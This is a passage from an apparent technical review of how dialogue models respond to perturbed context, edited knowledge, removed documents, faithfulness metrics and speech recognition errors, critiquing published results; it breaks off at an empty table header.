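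Sankar and colleagues conclude that the models are rarely sensitive to most of the perturbations, a broader claim than their numbers support. On MutualFriends, leaving the transformer with only the last utterance raised its perplexity from 10.63 to 30.74. On bAbI, shuffling the utterances raised the plain LSTM's perplexity from 1.28 to 44.89. A small rise in points can also be a large relative change. The transformer's clean perplexity on bAbI was 1.07, close to the minimum of 1, because the dialogues are very predictable. Deleting the nouns added only 0.37 points, but the average surprise per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rose about fivefold. The transformer's insensitivity to word order is the most consistent result. Shuffling the words raised its perplexity by 0.15 points on DailyDialog, 0.07 on MutualFriends, 0.01 on Persona Chat and 0.00 on bAbI.

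### Training on shuffled conversations

In *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020) damaged the training data instead of the test data. They shuffled the utterances within each DailyDialog conversation and compared models trained on the shuffled conversations with models trained on the originals. If a model learns from the order of turns, it should perform worse after training on shuffled conversations.

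They compared the models by perplexity on intact test conversations and by probing. In probing, researchers freeze a trained model, run text from another task through it and train a small classifier on the model's internal vectors. If the classifier can predict what kind of answer a question calls for, the vectors must contain that information. The eight probing tasks included identifying question types, contradictions between speakers, and the user's intention and mood.

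Average probing accuracy differed by at most about 2 points between models trained on ordered dialogues and models trained on shuffled ones, and Saleh and colleagues conclude that the models do not exploit the turn-taking structure of dialogue. The probing tasks were poorly suited to showing this, partly because two of the eight consist of single utterances, where the order of turns cannot help. Averaged pretrained word vectors, which ignore word order, also outperformed the internal states of every model compared.

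The perplexity results suggest the opposite. Saleh and colleagues describe the average difference as less than 2 points, but their tables give gaps of 1.5 to 3.1 points and an average of 2.15. The model with the lowest perplexity, a recurrent network with attention, pretrained on Wikipedia, had learned something from the order of turns, because shuffled training raised its perplexity from 16.5 to 19.6. That is a rise of 19 per cent, a larger relative rise than any in the DailyDialog table above.

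### Edits that should and should not change the reply

Niu and Bansal tested both kinds of error on the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, which contains a million technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. One Should-Not-Change edit paraphrases "How old are you" as "What's your age", and one Should-Change edit turns "I want some coffee" into "I don't want some coffee".

They scored replies with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's terms that also occur in the human reply) and recall (the share of the human reply's terms that the model produced). Activity F1 covers technical verbs such as "install", and entity F1 covers technical nouns such as "root". The table gives both scores for VHRED, a recurrent network. The last column gives the word-vector similarity between VHRED's replies to the original and edited contexts, where 1 means no difference.

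| Edit | Should the reply change? | Activity F1 | Entity F1 | Similarity of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.94 | 3.52 | |
| Neighbouring words swapped | No | 6.10 | 3.42 | 0.71 |
| Common words such as "the" dropped | No | 5.49 | 3.44 | 0.50 |
| Words replaced from a paraphrase database | No | 5.38 | 3.18 | 0.58 |
| Paraphrase written by a neural model | No | 4.25 | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| Grammar errors added | No | 5.60 | 3.09 | 0.58 |
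| Negation added | Yes | 6.06 | 3.42 | 0.69 |
| Word replaced by its antonym | Yes | 5.85 | 3.56 | 0.66 |

Generated paraphrases cut activity F1 by 28 per cent, while negation left it unchanged within the margin of error. A second model, trained with a penalty for dull replies, behaved similarly, with activity F1 falling from 5.67 to 4.47 on paraphrases and to 5.61 after negation. Niu and Bansal conclude that the models were over-sensitive to rewording and did not respond to changes of meaning.

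Both parts of that conclusion need qualifying. Human raters gave the generated paraphrases an average of 3.26 out of 5 for preserving meaning, so some of the loss probably comes from paraphrases that left something out. In the negation test, a good reply will often mention installing whether or not the user could install the program, so F1 on technical verbs would not capture the difference.

Negation changed VHRED's replies (similarity 0.69), but swapping neighbouring words changed them about as much (0.71). The better-supported criticism is therefore that VHRED reacted to a reversed meaning no more strongly than to a harmless slip. Scores were also very low on clean input, at about 6 out of 100, so these models rarely produced the right technical terms even without perturbations.

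### Two agents exchanging random words

Niu and Bansal's other experiment is closer to knowledge-grounded dialogue because each agent has a private knowledge base. In the CoCoA task, which uses the same friend-finding game as MutualFriends, two bots each hold a list of friends with attributes such as school and employer, and they have to find the one friend on both lists. On each turn, a bot either writes a message or selects an entry as its guess. Each bot sees the other's guesses, and wrong guesses do not end the game.

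The bots ran on DynoNet, a model that stores its entries in a knowledge graph and updates it as the conversation goes on. None of the Ubuntu edits affected DynoNet, so Niu and Bansal tried much harsher ones.

| Messages between the bots | Games completed | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94% | 16.06 |
| Every word random | 82% | 22.87 |
| Every word random except entities | 95% | 17.19 |
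| Normal, but with misleading entities | 77% | 24.11 |

With all messages reduced to noise, the bots still found the shared friend in 82 per cent of games, because their guesses revealed what was on their lists. With the entities restored, they did as well as with normal messages. Niu and Bansal conclude that the bots used only the entities in each other's messages. The other words may have helped, but only slightly, since games took about one turn longer without them (17.19 against 16.06).

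By the standards of the DuConv tests, DynoNet would count as extremely robust, and it did rely on its knowledge base. But "two of my friends went to Yale" and "none of my friends went to Yale" contain the same entity, so a model that uses only entities cannot distinguish them. This weakness was hard to see in the game because repeated guessing can make up for a misunderstood message. Niu and Bansal took the misleading entities from the other bot's list but not from the shared entry. These entities lowered completion by 17 points, so DynoNet was sensitive to which entities appeared as well as to whether any appeared.

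### When an unchanged output misleads

A model that is insensitive to damage in its input may still use the information that was damaged, because the input can still contain the same information in another form. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, trained a model to put scrambled sentences back in order. It succeeded on 94.8 per cent of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only one order makes sense, but on 50.6 per cent of sentences like "Sam beats John", where either order does, which is no better than chance.

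They then gave scrambled sentences to RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, in seven classification tasks. Its answers tended to stay the same when the original order was easy to recover, although this estimate is uncertain and its interval just includes zero. Scrambling hardly affected judgments of whether a film review was positive, but it greatly affected answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage. "Titanic film who the directed?" has only one sensible reading, so a model that answers it correctly may still depend on word order in other questions.

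A model may also repair the damage. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) found that GPT-4 could almost completely restore sentences with scrambled letters, and *Word Form Matters* (2025) found that language models recover the meaning of such words gradually from layer to layer. Sankar and colleagues' two-layer transformer, trained on 13,000 short dialogues, is unlikely to have done anything similar, so it more likely ignored word order.

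Sometimes the reply does not need the missing information. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that 36.4 per cent of users' later turns in real chats with language models could be answered without any of the earlier conversation. *Can MLLMs Generalize to Multi-Party dialog?* (2025) removed 30 per cent of Llama 3 8B's context, always keeping the last two turns, and concluded that the model makes poor use of the longer history. But the results would look much the same if the last two turns usually contained everything the reply needed.

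Perplexity also dilutes local effects, because it averages over every token of the reply. If word order matters for one token in ten, such as a name, and shuffling halves the probability of that token, perplexity rises by only 7 per cent ($2^{1/10} \approx 1.07$). The transformer's rise of 0.5 per cent on DailyDialog is equivalent to one token in about 130 losing half its probability, which is tiny even after allowing for dilution. Perplexity also does not measure changes in the replies that the model itself would write.

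Large rises have a different weakness, since they may come from the strangeness of the input and not from the loss of information. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, separated the two by training a new model on each kind of damaged context. With $L$ the average surprise per token of a model trained and tested on the same kind of context, the share of useful information that the damage removes is

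$$\frac{L_{\text{damaged}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

where "none" stands for a model that does not see the additional context at all. The result is 0 if the damage costs nothing and 1 if the damaged text is as useless as no text.

O'Connor and Andreas found that when a model was trained on Wikipedia articles with everything but the nouns deleted from the earlier text, the deletion removed only 20 per cent of the information useful for predicting the words that followed soon after. When they trained a model on ordinary text and damaged the context only at test time, as Sankar and colleagues did, deleting words did much more harm. Part of the 2.60-point rise in perplexity after dropping nouns on DailyDialog may therefore reflect the transformer's unfamiliarity with text that has no nouns. However, unfamiliarity can only raise perplexity, so it cannot explain why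 shuffling words had so little effect.

O'Connor and Andreas also found that transformers can use word order. Shuffling all the earlier words removed 41 per cent of the useful information for the nearer words and 84 per cent for those further away. Shuffling only within groups of three words removed much less, 14 and 41 per cent respectively.

A model's size and training also affect its sensitivity. He, Liu and Cho (2019), in *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models*, repeated two of the ten perturbations on DailyDialog with a larger transformer. Shuffling words raised its perplexity by 12 per cent when it was trained on the dialogues alone, and by 41 per cent when it was first trained to predict the next sentence in news articles. Dropping 30 per cent of the words raised perplexity by 28 and 64 per cent respectively. The near-zero effect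 of shuffling in the original 2019 tests was thus partly a property of one very small model. Some of the larger rise may again reflect how unusual the damaged text is, since scrambled text is likely to be more unusual to a model trained on billions of words of fluent news.

### Questions that need the earlier conversation

A more direct test asks questions that a model can answer only by using the dialogue context. *CHARP* (Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues, 2024) builds one for FaithDial, a dataset of conversations in which the supplied text supports every reply. The paper first shortens the conversation, in a test like Sankar and colleagues'. GODEL, a model pre-trained on dialogue and fine-tuned on FaithDial, scored 15.5 on BLEU with the whole conversation, 14.3 with only the last turn and 13.1 with no conversation at all. An automatic detector of unsupported claims gave its best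 result in the last condition, where it flagged none of the replies. A model can be completely faithful to the supplied text by paraphrasing it, even if the reply doesn't address what the user asked.

To find out whether the models were ignoring the user, Ghaddar and colleagues rewrote 1,080 examples. In one, the user mentions early on that their sister is a baker in France, and later asks which other country might offer her good opportunities. The supplied text covers bakeries in both France and Germany, so the right answer is Germany. In an easier version of the same example, the last question itself rules out France. Human annotators judged how many replies properly answered the user:

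| Model | Easier version | Version that needs the history |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, fine-tuned on FaithDial | 23% | 10% |
| GODEL, fine-tuned on FaithDial | 21% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on FaithDial | 36% | 27% |
| Llama 2 7B, prompted with three examples | 26% | 13% |
| Mixtral, prompted with three examples | 71% | 64% |
| ChatGPT, prompted with three examples | 66% | 56% |

Ghaddar and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned models' poor results to FaithDial, which they think trains models to ignore the conversation. The strongest evidence is that about half of Flan-T5's replies to either version copied or lightly reworded all of the supplied text, including the irrelevant part. The gap between the two versions is weaker evidence, because it was 7 to 13 points for every model in the table, prompted or fine-tuned.

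The automatic scores did not reflect most of this. The detector flagged 16 per cent of the correct human replies as unsupported, compared with 0.6 per cent of GODEL's replies to the harder version. A perturbation study that relied on such a detector would have rated the copying models as faithful and robust.

### Word order in current models

The LSTMs, VHRED, DynoNet and the two-layer transformer are outdated dialogue models, and their results don't show how current models would behave. Most evidence about how current models use word order comes from tasks other than dialogue, and the findings vary greatly by task.

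In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They shuffled all the words of that working and made each model answer immediately from the shuffled text. The table shows accuracy with the intact and shuffled working.

| Model | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
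| OLMo 3.1 32B | 78% → 78% | 56% → 0.3% | 58% → 48% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91% → 62% | 50% → 31% | 71% → 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89% → 90% | 63% → 27% | 79% → 70% |

Shuffling the working did not reduce the accuracy of two of the three models on mathematics problems. These models were still using the working, because masking its digits reduced their accuracy to zero. The answer is a number that usually appears somewhere in the working, so a model can find it even when the order is scrambled. All three models lost much of their accuracy on programming problems, where the answer depends on the order of instructions. A question about a film's director may be more like the mathematics problems, since shuffling leaves the name in a triple intact, but the study did not test dialogue.

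Measurements of internal representations suggest that current models are sensitive to word order. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared how different models represent the same sentences. The similarity was 0.47 for intact sentences, 0.44 when one of the models received a paraphrase and 0.22 when it received scrambled words. Scrambled and intact sentences looked almost alike in the first layer, and the difference grew in later layers.

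Order can also matter where it should not. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models many items to process at once, and the accuracy of every model tested differed by at least 40 points between the best and worst item orders.

Current models often rely too much on the conversation history. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for code that groups data with one method and later asks for a different method. The model carries over a setting from the first program, which introduces a bug, but writes correct code when its earlier reply is missing from the context. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and Ostuni (2026) tested ten language models and also found that open-weight models frequently kept using outdated context after a change of topic, even when the user signalled the change explicitly.

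Removing part of the history can improve a reply. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 90 per cent of tasks without its own earlier replies in the context and 69 per cent with them. Sankar and colleagues' interpretation cannot account for this result, because it treats every change in the output as evidence that the model was making good use of what the edit removed.

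## Replaced entities and edited knowledge

Deleting or shuffling the conversation shows how much a model depends on the dialogue context. To test whether a reply depends on the supplied knowledge, researchers leave the conversation unchanged and edit the facts. A model can correctly name the director of *Titanic* without using the supplied triple. If researchers change the director in the triple to Ridley Scott, a reply naming him suggests that the model used the triple, while a reply naming James Cameron suggests that it did not.

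| Reply when K holds (Titanic, director, Ridley Scott) | Likely origin |
|---|---|
| Ridley Scott | The supplied triple |
| James Cameron | Parametric knowledge, or a link between title and name from the training dialogues |
| Steven Spielberg | Neither: the edit disturbed the model without informing it |
| "It's a wonderful film" | Unclear |

The test must measure both whether the reply changed and whether it changed to the new fact. The DuConv scores for corrupted graphs measured neither. If the model still answers "James Cameron", it ignored the triple, but the test doesn't show whether the old answer came from parametric knowledge or from the wording of the question.

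### Replies after a graph update

In *DyKgChat*, Tuan, Chen and Lee (2019) built such a test from television scripts, because characters' friends, enemies and homes change as a story goes on. They used a Chinese palace drama and the American sitcom *Friends*, each with a knowledge graph based on fan-written wikis. After a model had replied to a line of dialogue, they went into the graph, replaced the entity the model had named with a random one, and ran the model again. The change rate is the share of replies that differed from the original. The accurate change rate is the share in which the new entity replaced the old one.

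| Model | Drama: reply changed | Drama: new entity named | *Friends*: reply changed | *Friends*: new entity named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network | 31.8% | 1.2% | 19.2% | 0.9% |
| Topic-aware model | 68.3% | 2.0% | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| Knowledge-aware model | 90.9% | 13.1% | 50.9% | 2.8% |
| Qadpt | 77.3% | 66.7% | 38.6% | 30.9% |

The first three models, adapted from earlier systems, responded to changes in the graph but did not reliably reflect those changes in their replies. The knowledge-aware model changed nine in ten of its replies on the drama but named the new entity in about one in eight. It would have ranked as the most responsive of the four models on a test that measured only whether replies changed.

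Qadpt, which Tuan and colleagues designed for the task, did much better because it chooses entities by walking through the graph. At each step of the reply it decides whether to write an ordinary word or an entity. For an entity, it computes

$$\mathbf{k}_t = \mathbf{s}^{\top} (\mathbf{R}_t \mathbf{A})^{6}$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ marks the entities in the user's message, $\mathbf{A}$ records which triples the graph contains, and $\mathbf{R}_t$ holds the probability of following each type of relation from each entity. The result $\mathbf{k}_t$ gives the probability of ending at each entity after six steps. Since $\mathbf{A}$ comes straight from the current graph, an edit redirects the walk without any retraining. The other models turn triples into vectors and combine them, so one changed triple can get lost among the rest. Qadpt had limits too. When Tuan and colleagues changed the last two steps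 of the path instead of one, it named the new entity in only 17 per cent of cases on either series.

Word-overlap scores did not show these differences. On the drama, BLEU-2 was 14.2 for a model with no graph, 15.7 for the memory network and 14.5 for Qadpt.

The test was easier than a live conversation in that Tuan and colleagues built each small graph from the shortest paths between the entities in the user's message and those in the human reply, so the graph already pointed towards the right answer. When they shuffled the whole graph, the older models seemed to do well, with accurate change rates of 62 to 79 per cent on the drama, but any entity from the new graph counted as accurate in that test.

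### Removing the right document

Some dialogue systems retrieve their knowledge from a large document collection. If the retriever rarely finds the right document during training, the response generator may memorise facts instead of using the retrieved text. Mishra, Madan and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Learning for Unsupervised Knowledge Grounded Dialogs*, tested for this by removing every document belonging to the test set from the index. A model that still replied well would have to be relying on something other than those documents, so a large drop in reply quality is the good outcome here.

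They tested four systems on OR-QuAC, a set of conversational questions about Wikipedia articles. One paired a ready-made search model with GPT-2. RAG trained search and writing together. VRAG, their method, also used the human reply to look for documents during training, and pre-VM did the same with a short list of documents fixed in advance. The last two columns below are calculated by applying the published percentage drops to the published clean scores.

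| System | Right document ranked first | BLEU-1, full index | Drop | Points lost | BLEU-1 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search model + GPT-2 | 19.8% | 13.65 | 42.3% | 5.77 | 7.88 |
| pre-VM | 17.7% | 11.44 | 41.9% | 4.79 | 6.65 |
| RAG | 24.2% | 12.88 | 36.8% | 4.74 | 8.14 |
| VRAG | 26.0% | 13.97 | 43.2% | 6.04 | 7.93 |

Mishra and colleagues take VRAG's larger drop as a sign that it memorised less. The remaining scores support that claim less strongly, since three of the four systems ended within 0.3 points of each other. VRAG fell furthest mainly because it started highest. Some of the remaining score is probably chance overlap on common words, which any fluent reply would have.

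The drop also reflects more than the loss of the right document. Mishra and colleagues published a second version of BLEU-1 that counts a reply as zero unless the system had fetched the right document. VRAG scored 5.61 on it, so replies written from the right document contributed 5.61 of its 13.97 points on standard BLEU-1. Removing the test documents lowered its standard score by 6.04 points, more than VRAG could have lost on those replies alone. The other three systems show the same pattern. The removal must also have hurt replies written from other documents, perhaps because related passages disappeared along with the right ones.

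A reply can depend heavily on the supplied text and still be useless to the user. In one example, a user asked what happened after the wrestler Billy Graham lost his lawsuit over steroids. RAG retrieved passages about steroids in other sports and replied with a sentence about the perjury case against the baseball player Barry Bonds.

### Separating the conversation from the knowledge

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation*, borrow a formula from causal inference to separate the conversation's direct effect on the reply from its effect through the facts that the system selects. Let $f(d,k)$ be the output for conversation $d$ and the knowledge $k$ selected for it, $d^*$ an empty conversation and $k^*$ the knowledge that the system would select for an empty conversation. Then

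$$\underbrace{f(d,k) - f(d^*,k^*)}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{f(d,k) - f(d^*,k)}_{\text{direct effect of the conversation}} + \underbrace{f(d^*,k) - f(d^*,k^*)}_{\text{effect through the knowledge}}$$

In the *Titanic* example, the middle term compares the model's reply given the full conversation with the reply it would give if it had the triple but no conversation. If the two replies are identical, the conversation had no direct effect.

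Yu and colleagues do not report either effect as a number. They use the direct effect to choose words, picking the one that maximises

$$p(w \mid d, k) - \lambda(i)\, p(w \mid d^*, k), \qquad \lambda(i) = 0.3^{\,i-1}$$

where $i$ tracks the position in the reply and both probabilities also depend on the words already written. A word loses points if the model would have written it from the knowledge regardless of the conversation. The penalty shrinks quickly, so it mostly affects the first few words. In practice $d^*$ still contains the user's latest question, because without one the model would not produce anything like a reply. The subtraction therefore isolates the influence of the earlier turns, which is narrower than the influence of the conversation as a whole.

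Annotators sorted replies on KdConv into factual, generic and spurious:

| Model | Decoding | Factual | Generic | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM (10 billion parameters) | Ordinary | 46.1% | 20.2% | 39.0% |
| GLM (10 billion parameters) | With subtraction | 61.7% | 21.0% | 17.3% |
| Transformer-XL (2.9 billion) | Ordinary | 23.9% | 26.4% | 49.8% |
| Transformer-XL (2.9 billion) | With subtraction | 36.0% | 33.5% | 30.5% |

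The gain for GLM is uncertain because its ordinary row adds up to 105 per cent, so at least one figure must be wrong. Transformer-XL's rows do add up, and its spurious replies fell by 19 points, but about a third of that drop went to generic replies, which avoid errors by giving no facts. GLM benefited less in live chats, where its average score for factual errors fell by 15 per cent, from 0.226 to 0.191.

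These results suggest that some errors occur because a model continues the supplied text instead of relating it to the conversation. The copied replies in the CHARP tests fit this explanation, but they don't show how much of an ordinary reply comes from the conversation and how much from the knowledge.

### Unfamiliar names in the conversation

Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021) also replaced entities in the dialogue itself in *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, using a dataset of more than 10,000 conversations about trains, hotels, restaurants and similar services. The task is dialogue state tracking, in which a model records what the user wants, such as "train destination: Cambridge". Systems use this record to query a database, so a wrong entry retrieves the wrong knowledge.

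Cambridge is the destination in half of the train conversations, although 13 destinations occur, so a model can often be right by guessing it. In one example, the user gave only a day of travel. SimpleTOD, one of the trackers, correctly recorded Wednesday but added Cambridge as the destination, though nobody had mentioned it. The ordinary test set can't reveal this guessing because Cambridge dominates there too.

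Qian and colleagues made a test set in which every entity was new to the models, taking replacements from another dataset. For example, "Bridge Guest House" became "Best Western of Long Beach". Joint goal accuracy, the share of turns in which the whole record is correct, dropped by 29 per cent, although a model that copied names from the conversation should have performed well. Small error rates for individual entries can cause a large drop in this measure. If a record has five entries and each is wrong 7 per cent of the time, about 30 per cent of records contain a mistake ($1 - 0.93^5 \approx 0.30$).

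Qian and colleagues suggest memorised entities as the cause, but the new names may also have been unsuited to the conversations. *Robust Dialogue State Tracking with Weak Supervision and Sparse Data* (2022) compared that test set with another, where invented but meaningful values replaced most of the originals, leaving 84 per cent of values unknown to the models. Its trackers lost less accuracy on the invented values than on the names from the other dataset. If unfamiliarity were the whole problem, the invented values should have been about as hard. A mismatch between the new names and the setting of the conversations probably accounts for some of the 29 per cent.

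Neither test measured replies, but a model that puts a familiar name into its record of the conversation may well do the same in a reply.

### Facts that contradict what a model learned

In large language models, parametric knowledge, which is learned in training, competes most strongly with the supplied knowledge. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on standalone questions. They asked each model a question without any evidence and had it write a passage supporting its answer. They then picked a different answer of the same type and had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting that one. They discarded a question if either passage failed to support its answer, or if the model changed its answer after reading its own passage. Finally, they showed the model one or both kinds of passage and had it choose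 between the remembered answer, the contradicting answer and "uncertain".

They summarise the choices with the memorisation ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c}$$

where $f_m$ counts remembered answers and $f_c$ contradicting ones. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities, the ratio was 3.7 per cent for ChatGPT and 8.9 per cent for GPT-4 when all the evidence contradicted them. With one passage on each side it rose to 43.0 and 65.4 per cent. The order of the passages could matter more than their content. Llama 2 7B stuck with its own answer 33 per cent of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 83 per cent of the time when it came last.

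The models kept their memorized answers much more often when Xie and colleagues only swapped the entity in an existing passage, as earlier studies had done. ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. after reading that London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the incoherence of the edited text, since the monument still points to the old answer. The same problem can arise when researchers edit a knowledge graph but leave the conversation unchanged. If a user has just said that the director of *Titanic* also made *Avatar*, the conversation contradicts a triple edited to name another director, and "James Cameron" may be a reasonable answer given the evidence.

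Those models are now history, and the 2025 tests by Sheikhi and colleagues used correct triples, not contradictory ones.

The clearest recent evidence comes from *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers gave four open models, two OLMo and two Qwen with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a one-sentence document followed by a question such as "What is the capital of France?" They told the models to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted what the models knew, and otherwise to answer from memory. They then asked each model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge.

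| Document | Answer | Source the model reported |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Document |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Document |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Own knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Own knowledge |

In most conditions, 92 to 100 per cent of runs followed this pattern. The exception was OLMo 3 7B with an irrelevant fact, at 81 to 82 per cent, mainly because it refused to answer. These models therefore almost always followed short, contradictory documents when instructed to, which is a much easier case than a long conversation with dozens of facts.

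The first row shows why a model's own report of its source cannot replace an edited-knowledge test. The model attributed "Paris" to the document, but it could give that answer without the document, which may have made no difference. To study how such reports arise, Afendulev and colleagues waited until a model had answered, then deleted the document from its cache (the stored internal values for text it has already read) or replaced it with a different one. The reported source never changed on any of the four models, although each could quote the new document when asked. When the researchers copied in the cached values of the question and answer from another run with the same wording, the reported source switched to match that run every time.

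The report thus depends on a trace left while the model was answering, not on rereading the document. It is unclear whether the trace records that the document contained the answer or that the model used it, but it does have some connection to use. When the two smaller models' internal values were pushed along the same direction as they answered, the models switched source, against their instructions. Between 51 and 71 per cent of answers moved from the document to memory, and between 73 and 85 per cent moved the other way. Random pushes of equal size usually switched at most 4 per cent, though one condition reached 24 per cent.

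### Scoring faithfulness

In longer replies, simply looking for one name is no longer enough, and researchers need a measure of how far the knowledge supports the whole reply. Automatic measures fall into four groups:

- Overlap measures count the words that the reply shares with the knowledge.
- Similarity measures compare the two texts as vectors, or use a trained model to score them.
- Question-based measures turn the reply into questions and check whether the knowledge gives the same answers.
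- Inference measures use a classifier to judge whether the knowledge implies the reply.

*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced the BEGIN benchmark, which contains about 12,000 replies by four fine-tuned models on the datasets Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG (conversations about films) and TopicalChat. Three annotators labelled each reply as fully supported by the knowledge given to the model, not fully supported, or generic, such as "I don't know about that". About 70 per cent were not fully supported.

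Every measure gave supported replies higher scores on average, but all of them depended on word overlap. Unsupported replies that copied long stretches of the knowledge scored higher on average than supported replies that rephrased it. Suppose the knowledge is "James Cameron directed Titanic and Ridley Scott directed Alien". The reply "Ridley Scott directed Titanic" is false, yet all its words occur in the knowledge. "Cameron made it" is true, but only one of its three words does. One of the models in BEGIN made an error of this kind. Its knowledge listed Ringo Starr and George Carlin among the narrators of a children's programme, and it replied that Starr had created Pokémon and Carlin had directed it.

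The question-based measure did best on rephrased replies, where it still separated supported from unsupported ones. For the false *Titanic* reply, it might generate the question "Who directed *Titanic*?", find "James Cameron" in the knowledge, and detect the mismatch. It could not distinguish generic replies from unsupported ones, which matters because admitting ignorance is better than inventing a fact.

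The measures worked less well with longer knowledge passages, which average 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and 271 in TopicalChat. On the latter two, the similarity and question-based measures gave supported and unsupported replies nearly identical scores. The best classifier reached an F1 of 46 per cent, averaged over the three labels, whereas individual annotators matched the majority label with a precision above 95 per cent. BEGIN did not test large language models as judges, such as the one in the hidden-entity test by Sheikhi and colleagues, so these figures don't measure how often such judges err.

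The mistakes that matter most in edited-knowledge tests are hard to detect. Das, Saha and Srihari (2023), in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, had people check replies by a GPT-2 model trained on OpenDialKG. Between 21 and 37 per cent of the replies contained an unsupported entity or misused a fact, depending on the decoding method. The most common error, in 9 to 16 per cent of replies, was an entity similar to the right one but missing from the relevant part of the knowledge graph. Such a reply may differ from a faithful one by only a name, so its overlap score barely changes.

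### Human replies that ignore the knowledge

Fine-tuned models learn from human conversations, and many of those are unfaithful too. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) had two linguists examine 200 human replies from each of the three datasets in BEGIN. They counted anything missing from the supplied text as a hallucination, even opinions, personal stories and true facts from elsewhere. They then judged replies by models trained on the same data. The table shows the share of replies that were wholly or partly unsupported.

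| Dataset | Human replies | GPT-2 | DoHA (based on BART) | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

A larger check of 4,000 Wizard of Wikipedia replies by crowdworkers found that 74.4 per cent were unsupported. Most of the unsupported human replies were subjective, such as a speaker mentioning a favourite band. The workers were chatting naturally, and few of these replies would count as lies, but they give a model trained to imitate them examples of setting the knowledge aside.

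Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, found that 44 per cent of the human replies in the Wizard of Wikipedia training set used the first person, and that a classifier judged only 23 per cent of the replies to follow from the evidence. This is close to the 24.1 per cent that linguists judged fully supported in the audit.

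These numbers affect how to read a drop in BLEU. If the human reference took nothing from the knowledge, editing the knowledge can hardly lower the score, even if the model follows every edit. The linguists did not examine DuConv, so the percentages can't be applied to it, but the gain from adding knowledge differs so much between the Chinese datasets that their references probably also differ in how much they draw on the knowledge.

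Rashkin and colleagues kept the mixed data and labelled each training reply by whether it used the first person, how many of its words came from the evidence and whether a classifier judged that the evidence implied it. When generating, they always asked for the faithful style. With T5, another fine-tuned language model, the share of replies that the classifier judged to follow from the evidence rose from 45 to 89 per cent on familiar topics. The same classifier had produced the training labels, so this figure overstates how well the method works. CTRL in the table above uses the same approach and had by far the fewest unsupported replies on Wizard of Wikipedia. But the linguists found that 42 per cent of its replies there were faithful to the evidence but did not fit the conversation, mostly because they copied large parts of the evidence whatever the user had said.

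## Speech recognition errors

In most of the tests so far, researchers altered the input deliberately, by deleting words or editing facts. Speech recognition is the best-documented source of natural noise, because researchers can find every error by comparing the automatic transcript with a human transcript of the same audio. Typed messages cannot be checked this way, because only the user knows what they meant to type.

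A recogniser can substitute one word for another, delete a word or insert one that nobody said. If $S$, $D$ and $I$ count these errors and $N$ is the number of words spoken, the word error rate is

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a user asks "Who directed the film Titanic?" The transcripts "who directed film titanic" and "who directed the film botanic" both have a word error rate (WER) of 20 per cent, since each has one error in five words. Omitting "the" does no harm, but "botanic" replaces the word that a system needs to find the right triple.

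Names are especially at risk of being misheard. *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models* (2025) found that recognisers tend to make errors on less frequent words, and that a lower word error rate (WER) does not always lead to better results when a language model uses the transcript. On one set of recordings, the recogniser with a WER of 2.76 per cent led to slightly more errors at the end of the pipeline than the one with 4.41 per cent. In *SpokenWOZ* (2023), a benchmark of spoken task-oriented conversations, language models tended to copy misheard words straight into their record of the user's request.

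### Topical-Chat without the knowledge

*Are Neural Open-Domain Dialog Systems Robust to Speech Recognition Errors* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia et al., 2020) tested TransferTransfo, a chatbot fine-tuned from the original GPT, on Topical-Chat, a dataset in which pairs of crowdworkers discuss topics they have read about. The chatbot was trained on written conversations and saw only the user's last turn during testing.

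They simulated recognition errors at four rates, using a program that had learned typical confusions from real transcripts. The model then had to write a reply and, in a separate task, pick the human reply from five candidates, where guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. F1 measures the overlap in single words between the model's reply and the human one. These are the results on frequently discussed topics:

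| User's last turn | Perplexity | F1 | Right reply chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
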